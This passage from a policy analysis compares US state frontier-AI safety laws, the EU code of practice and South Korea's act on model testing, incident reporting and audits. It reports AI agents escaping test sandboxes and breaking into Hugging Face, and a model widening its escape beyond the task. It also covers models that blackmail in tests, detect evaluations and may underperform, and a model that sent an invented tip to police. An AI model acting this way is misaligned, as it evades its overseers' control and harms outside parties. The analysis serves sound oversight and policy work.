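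After training, and before any release or internal use that the bill's ban covered, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to reevaluate its procedures and safeguards every year.

The bill required the developer to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". For a trial with novices, that would mean recording how the developer chose them, what they already knew, what instructions and how much time they had, the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards and the grading rules. An outsider could then repeat the trial, though with a small sample the result might differ.

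The replication clause set a standard for the records but gave no outsider a right to see them or to use the model. An auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, and the attorney general could have obtained records in a lawsuit, but a university researcher could not have demanded them. The clause also required recording only "as and when reasonably possible", which might have excused a developer that reconstructed its notes later. A drafter who wants replication should name someone who may carry it out and require the developer to give them access to the version of the model that was tested.

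### The ten subjects of a framework

California and New York require a large developer's safety framework to cover the same ten subjects, which appear in the final text of SB 53 and in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate:

1. how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices
2. how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
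3. how it applies safeguards based on those assessments
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. when it updates the framework, and when it considers a model changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
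8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Illinois follows the same pattern. LegiScan lists risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, governance, outside evaluation and internal use among the subjects in SB 315.

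The list covers every step of an assessment, so it is a good outline for a safety plan. But none of the three laws requires a particular test, a minimum number of participants or a threshold that would stop a release. A test becomes compulsory only once the developer commits to it in its own framework.

That gives the developer much discretion, because the design of a test can change its result. In a research post described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned that scores can shift when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are changed to open ones. It also warned that a model may handle a dangerous request well in the first message and badly by the fifth. Under the state laws, one company could test single questions, another could test long conversations, and both could publish their results as assessments of the same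 risk.

A legislature could narrow this freedom without naming specific tests. It could require each assessment to use open-ended tasks, include attempts spread over many messages, and report the statistical uncertainty. These requirements would probably go out of date more slowly than a list of benchmarks.

### Summaries in transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These facts don't show whether anyone has tested the model for danger.

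A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the same four items for SB 315. A truthful statement that no third-party evaluator took part would satisfy the third item. All three states accept a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a model, in place of a separate document.

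Someone who reads only a summary could learn that a model scored below the company's threshold without learning how many people took the test or how close they came. California and New York also let developers redact trade secrets and information whose publication would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

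New York may be able to ask developers for more without a new statute. Its office within the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to require that transparency reports include sample sizes and grading rules. It would have a harder time ordering a developer to run a test, because the clause concerns information.

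### Models in use inside the company

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. The risks may be greater during this period because employees often work with stronger models than the public can use, and AI agents inside the company may have access to its code, computing clusters and monitoring systems.

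The laws require a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office in New York. In Illinois they go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule" by giving written notice. New York's rule is safer to copy because its office must agree to the alternative.

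The words "any assessment" create a gap, because a developer that makes no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarize. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, but could provide for assessments only once a year. A drafter who wants a quarterly check should require an assessment each quarter, and also one before the first extensive internal use of a more capable model.

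According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, by 2026 a vice president at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with state law had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the company may still comply, since the law requires it to describe how it manages internal risk but sets no minimum.

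METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company would run without its authorization. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, which is useful evidence that outsiders can assess internal use at several competing companies when the companies let them. But participation was voluntary, and none of the state summaries has to include such an assessment.

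### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The safeguards were supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that its safety report had clarified the framework's ambiguous wording.

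The dispute therefore also depended on a test result. OpenAI said that proxy evaluations and its internal experts' judgment had shown no long-range autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

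The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation had produced no public finding when Nolan reported it. Even a full investigation might not have settled the matter, because the law did not say how to measure autonomy and the framework left it unclear whether autonomy was relevant. A drafter could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to state, before testing, which result would trigger each safeguard, and to treat an inconclusive result as reaching the threshold.

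### The European Union's Article 55 and its code

Unlike the state laws, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The evaluations must use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and they must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

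The Safety and Security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice sets out the method that the article leaves out. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework and gives the Commission access to it. For each model, the company then looks for systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for others and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. The US state definition of catastrophic risk covers versions of the first three risks but does not cover manipulation.

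The company analyzes each risk using published research, past incidents, evaluations of the model and estimates of the risk's likelihood and severity. It defines measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, and explains why it would accept the risk in each tier. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take further measures, such as restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model.

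The rules on evaluations address many of the weaknesses that the state laws leave developers to deal with. A signatory must aim for results that are scientifically sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. Its testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with as much effort as a realistic attacker could manage, and must reduce the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming. They need enough time, computing power and access to the model to do this. The signatory must also test whether its safeguards withstand attack.

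The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. For the search, the code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible way to handle a shortage of evaluators, though a company could be tempted to require qualifications so strict that nobody meets them.

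The signatory puts all this in a model report for the Commission, normally by the time it places the model on the European market. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risk acceptable and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator can use the samples to check whether an answer graded as harmless was harmless. For its most capable models, the signatory must generally update the report at least every six months. The public may see less than under the state laws, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

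Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding whether or not a company signs. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign, and does not follow an official European standard, has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

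The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act lets the Commission talk with a developer before making a formal demand, so early enforcement may be hard to see from outside. Four months is also too short to tell whether these powers have changed how developers test.

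South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, states its requirements briefly and leaves the details to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It covers AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations along with further criteria. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and defying the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The duty to reduce risk is firmer than anything in the US state laws, but the fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue.

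### Who should write the detail

Developers know their models best and can change a test within days, which is an advantage when tests quickly stop being useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. A statute that had named those tests would still require developers to run them, even though they could no longer show whether a model was approaching a threshold. But the developer also decides what counts as passing, and it has a financial stake in the result.

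If a regulator specified the test, every company would have to use the same one, and the public could compare results. The regulator would need staff who could design such tests and replace them often, and would have to pay them salaries that compete with those at developers. If a test is fixed and public, its questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to pass without making the model safer. The regulator could keep part of the test secret, but then a developer could not check in advance whether its model would pass.

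A code can be detailed and still allow for exceptions. Experts can revise it without amending the statute, and developers can use another method if they justify the choice. Under the European code, each company still proposes its own risk tiers and decides what it considers acceptable. The main difference from the state laws is that a regulator can reject those decisions. A state that copied the code without giving an official that power would get longer frameworks, but companies would still make the final decision.

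It is probably best for the statute to require each step of the assessment and set the minimum qualities of a test, such as realistic effort, stated uncertainty and outside participation. A code could describe current methods. Among states that have enacted laws, New York is closest to this arrangement because its office can make rules, though the legislature would have to add a duty to assess and reduce risk.

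### Checking one report against three texts

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card of the kind that can serve as a transparency report under the state laws. Its biology section is a good test case because it concerns one of the listed catastrophic risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the main results of a trial in which teams used the model on demanding scientific problems.

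One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical risk.

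| Text | What it asks about this trial | How the published results compare |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | A summary of the assessment and its results | Met for this trial |
| SB 1047 | Records that let a third party repeat the procedure | The results alone are not enough; a repeat also needs the task instructions, grading rules and model settings |
| EU code | A sound test, outside evaluation, measurable tiers and a justified decision | The results support the decision, but the figure that would have crossed the threshold is unclear |

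The state laws set the easiest test to pass. A developer could have passed it with, for example, a sentence saying that a trial with experts had found the model below the threshold.

Compliance with SB 1047 would have depended on the records the developer retained, so a short public account could not have proved a violation. The account does show why those records matter. The participants and graders estimated what people could have done without the model. With the records, an outsider could repeat the trial, add a comparison group that worked without the model, and measure the difference directly.

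For the European code, the most important omission is the figure for crossing the biology threshold. thezvi agrees that the model probably had not crossed it, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing. If a 15-day saving and near-unanimity among participants are not enough, a reader needs to know whether 30 days would be, or whether the result depends entirely on the feasibility score. The Commission could ask Anthropic for that answer, but Californian officials have no comparable power to make a company justify where it set its threshold.

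### When a reassuring result is weak evidence

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also publishes risk reports covering all its models, every three to six months under its current policy. In the August 2026 report, which is 186 pages long, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld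 from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. This makes the criticism credible, but a law should not depend on a company's willingness to let critics publish.

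A statute should require developers to state what a low risk estimate depends on and what change would overturn it, because the reason for the estimate matters as much as the estimate. If the risk is low because the model's safeguards work, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too. But the estimate may not hold for the next release if it depends on the model lacking the ability to do much harm. A statute that requires only "results" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

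METR had much greater access for its next reviews, but redaction became a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Developers could use a similar claim of trade secrecy to justify redactions under the state laws, so officials need access to the unredacted version to check such a conclusion.

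Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models released since then may well do better.

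There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and misbehavior rose in some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

A well-known test can give misleading results even if the model does not intend to deceive. In one version of an experiment set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models scored zero on the original test after Anthropic changed its training. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that prior knowledge of the test could have affected the results. The later models may be better behaved, or they may have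 learned what to do in that scenario.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. Exame describes another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to create examples of how to use web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and sent it to the police through a real form. Anthropic said the message went to spam. The company then restricted internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. A law that requires realistic testing should also require containment, or developers may harm outsiders while trying to comply.

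A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Good conduct is even weaker evidence of safety if the model could detect that it was being tested. A statute can therefore make safeguards automatic after a high score and require supporting evidence before a developer relies on a low one. That evidence could include outside tests, examination of the model's internal workings and monitoring of its behavior in real use.

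The statute should also require developers to report signs that a model recognized its tests. The state laws' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a company that honestly reported a good score, even if the score was misleading because the model had recognized the tests. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if the company knew that the model had recognized most of the tests and didn't report it.

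## Requiring reports of safety incidents

Tests before release will miss some dangers, and an event that reveals one in practice is often the best evidence a regulator can get. A duty to report incidents gives the state that evidence if the law's definition of an incident includes such events. The enacted laws differ most from the bills that preceded them in how they define an incident.

### Which events count

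SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act defined incidents by what they implied about risk. In the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, an incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- the model acted on its own in a way no user had requested
- somebody stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to its weights, or the weights escaped
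- technical or administrative controls failed critically
- somebody used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm

An event could count as an incident even if it injured nobody. The New York State Senate's text of the first RAISE Act had almost the same list and added known cases of critical harm. It also changed the test to require that the event provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". This wording is better. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and staff shut it down a minute later, the escape has hardly increased the risk of a catastrophe, because it is over, but it is good evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had thought.

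The enacted laws use the term "critical safety incident" and limit it to four kinds of event. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reappears almost word for word in New York and Illinois:

1. theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, if this leads to a death or physical injury
2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality
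3. loss of control of a frontier model, if this leads to a death or physical injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

The weights and loss-of-control limbs require an injury but set no minimum severity. A theft of weights that leads to one broken wrist is reportable, but the theft of a model that could help someone make a pathogen isn't reportable under the weights limb until somebody gets hurt. The limb on catastrophic risk probably applies only once the harm has passed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, when the state would very likely know about it without a report.

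Only the deception limb can produce a warning before anyone suffers harm, and it has several conditions. None of the statutes defines "deceptive techniques". The exclusion for evaluations is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke deception in tests and would otherwise have to report it, but the limits of the exclusion are unclear. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, before its release. A researcher asked the model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape, but arguably not the additional steps.

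The enacted definition also omits the older texts' "critical failure" of controls. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic found in one of its classifiers might have qualified under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act if it had raised the risk of critical harm enough, but it fits none of the four current kinds of incident. Gluck's comparison chart attributes the "demonstrable evidence" test to the final RAISE Act, but the phrase appears only in the first version.

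Drafters could make a small improvement by using a definition from elsewhere in SB 53. The chapter on employee protections separately defines a critical safety incident, and its definition also includes a breach of the weights that results in property damage or loss.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | Attorney general |
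| First RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division |
| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Final RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
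| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it has discovered an incident only when its investigators have confirmed every element of the statute's definition of an incident, including that the theft or loss of control caused the injury. Under a reasonable-belief test, the company has to report when the evidence would convince a reasonable person, even if its investigation is unfinished. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the reporting period as 15 days from the incident itself, but the statute does not say that.

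New York's wording weakens this test by joining two triggers with "or". A company that suspected an incident on Monday and confirmed it on Friday could claim its 72 hours began on Friday. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had the same defect. Illinois avoids it by using reasonable belief alone. A drafter who wants to keep both triggers could instead add "whichever is earlier".

Three days is enough time to write the report these laws require, though it is short for an investigation. The company has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. New York and California also require it to say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. All three laws let the company file an amended report, so it can correct mistakes in an early one. This weakens the argument for allowing 15 days, which is that a later report will contain fewer mistakes.

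The laws do not require a company to explain what caused an incident, so it could report a loss of control in three sentences without giving the cause. New York's office could fix this, because it has express power to consider requiring further information after an incident.

The European code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so signatories must report it even if nobody gets hurt. It makes sense for a breach to have a shorter deadline than a death, because an intruder can do more damage while investigators are still working. Signatories must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit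 a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws would benefit most from copying these follow-up duties.

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that receives ordinary reports. In California, the police might learn of an incident within a day and the Office of Emergency Services two weeks later. A drafter should require the developer to notify both at the same time.

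Who receives a report affects what a company will write in it. An attorney general can sue the company over what it reports, so lawyers will edit the report carefully. An emergency agency is less threatening and can coordinate a response, but it may have few people who understand AI. New York's specialized office is probably the best compromise, since it can develop expertise and must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general. The states may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of reports under their own laws, but only New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report.

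The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, although the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones.

### A theft of model weights, day by day

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, thieves copy the weights of a large developer's frontier model. The model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon if someone removed its safeguards. Nobody gets hurt. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, the company's security staff find logs showing that a file the size of the weights went to an unknown server. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 8, investigators confirm that the thieves have a complete copy.

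Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, the company would have had to report by 9 a.m. on Friday, March 5, if Tuesday's logs supported a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred. The thieves can now strip the safeguards from a dangerous model, which demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm. If they had taken a model with no dangerous abilities, the company might not have had to report. Under the European code, the company would have had until March 7 to report the theft.

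The enacted laws' provision on model weights does not require a report when thieves steal the weights but no one is injured. The provision on deception might apply if the model had tricked its developer in order to copy itself out, but in this case people stole the weights.

Now suppose that on Monday, March 22, the thieves use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured when equipment fails. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 23, the police show the company strong evidence that the attackers used its model. The company confirms the connection at 9 a.m. on March 30.

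| Text | Report due for the theft alone | Report due after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and first RAISE Act | March 5 | Probably a second report, by March 26 |
| SB 53 | None | April 7, or April 14 if "discovering" means confirming |
| Final RAISE Act | None | March 26, or April 2 if the company may count from its own determination |
| SB 315 | None | March 26 |
| EU code | March 7 | April 7 for serious harm to health, with updates on the theft in the meantime |

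On the reading most favorable to the company, California would learn of the theft 44 days after it happened. Most of that delay comes from the definition, not the 15-day deadline. Even a one-hour deadline would not have required a report before March 22.

The definition also undermines the 24-hour rule. Suppose that on March 10, before the hospital attack, the thieves had threatened to use the model to release a pathogen within a week. Lives would be in imminent danger, but the 24-hour duty applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses the danger, and a theft that has injured nobody does not count as one. Most companies would call the police anyway, but a drafter should still apply the 24-hour duty to any event involving a frontier model that creates an imminent danger to life.

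A large developer could also bind itself to report every theft of weights by promising to do so in its safety framework, but the law does not require it to make that promise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The definition faced its first major test in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to measure accurately how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

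Citing OpenAI's technical account, Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on July 21. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

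California did not require a report of the break-in. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". For three of the four kinds of incident, this is clearly right on the known facts. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody was injured. The damage was far below $1 billion. The agents broke into another company's systems, and no injury from access to OpenAI's weights was reported.

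The deception limb is harder to rule out. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means using deception to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within an isolated environment and did not ask the agents to leave it, so the exclusion probably did not apply, although KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

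The remaining questions are whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. Turning an internal software system into a covert message board, as the agents did, looks more like deception. They also used stolen credentials, though against Hugging Face and not OpenAI. As for the risk, the agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the listed routes to catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible because "deceptive techniques" is so vague, but the state could plausibly have reached the opposite conclusion.

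Both older texts would very probably have required a report, because the agents acted in a way nobody had requested and the controls meant to contain them failed critically. The agents' success against a real company was also strong evidence of an increased risk. These definitions also avoid an argument about who was to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. If the law covers any critical failure of controls, its drafters don't have to settle whether the agents "went rogue".

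Wiener said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The case supports him on incident reporting, but the state would not necessarily have received a report under SB 1047 before the public knew. If the 72-hour reporting period began when OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, it would have ended on July 22, a day after OpenAI's announcement. A reporting deadline also would not have shortened the longer delay, the eight days between the first access and OpenAI's detection of it.

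In August, OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that escaped its test environment and stayed inside the developer's own network, where the developer still had a chance to stop it. A legislature that adopts the proposal should include those escapes and require developers to report what the monitoring finds.

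### What the public can learn

SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to the state from California's public-records law because, according to its findings, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The agencies can share reports with other parts of government, and New York's exemption still applies to reports its office shares. But federal records law would apply to any report a federal agency receives, because a state exemption does not bind that agency.

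The earlier bills gave incident reports less protection from disclosure, perhaps by oversight. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have exempted safety protocols and auditors' reports from California's public-records law, but not incident reports. The attorney general would have had to rely on general exemptions to withhold those. The first RAISE Act had no confidentiality rule for incident reports either.

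The public will get yearly summaries of anonymized, combined information instead of the reports themselves. California's are due from January 1, 2027, New York's from January 1, 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029, so California has not yet had to publish any figures. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the official page for the law, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, but gives no count of those received.

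A summary may not reveal much when there are only a handful of large developers. Readers could probably guess the company from a detailed description of a single incident, so officials may remove most of the detail. A low count could mean that models are safe, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that the definition excluded them. On Snow's reading, the break-in at Hugging Face would not appear at all. A statute could make the summaries more useful by requiring them to include the number of reports of each kind, the typical delay before detection, and the causes.

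The public can also submit reports, which matters because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. All three states must review developers' reports but "may" review the rest. A drafter could also require review of reports from organizations that a model appears to have attacked.

### The case for reporting near misses

Aviation shows why regulators want reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

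The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Separate rules require airlines to notify investigators of certain serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody gets hurt.

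AI developers may also have weaknesses in common. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days of its announcement, and that a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An early report of any of these might have led the other companies to check their own test environments. The comparison with aviation has limits, because AI models change every few months and a lesson about one may not apply to the next. Lessons about containment should last longer, because companies can keep using the same kind of test environment for many models.

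A serious objection to the older definitions is that developers might report too many events. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and do something unrequested in one of every 100,000. That is 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. The older bills would have excluded most of these by requiring an increased risk of critical harm, but a cautious lawyer might report doubtful cases anyway, and a small state office could then miss the important reports.

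Reports can also leak, and an account of how an agent escaped might give an attacker a working method, particularly if the developer has not fixed the flaw. This risk is a good reason to keep reports confidential and to leave technical details out of the first notice. It is a weaker reason not to report at all, since the developer can tell the state that an escape happened without explaining how to repeat it.

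Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Fear of lawsuits can already discourage developers from investigating dangers, and a near-miss report would give plaintiffs more evidence. The states' public-records exemptions do not prevent a plaintiff from demanding the report in a lawsuit. Congress addressed the same problem in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for companies to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The act keeps the report itself out of evidence in court, but the underlying facts and ordinary company records remain available to plaintiffs. A state could copy that protection for its own courts.

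A workable statute would list a few events that developers must report within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt: the theft or escape of weights, an agent's escape from a test environment, an agent's unauthorized access to someone else's systems, and the failure of a major safeguard. Developers could report lesser events as quarterly totals. The receiving office should also send anonymized warnings to other developers as soon as it safely can, because they could release several models before a yearly summary appeared.

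## Checking compliance through audits, employees and official filings

Most of what the enacted laws require happens inside the company, so a developer can ignore its framework or misclassify an incident without outsiders noticing. Legislators have tried to address this with independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and filings with a state office. Illinois uses all three. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits or registration, and New York's act doesn't require audits or protect employees who report dangers.

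### The Illinois audit, step by step

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

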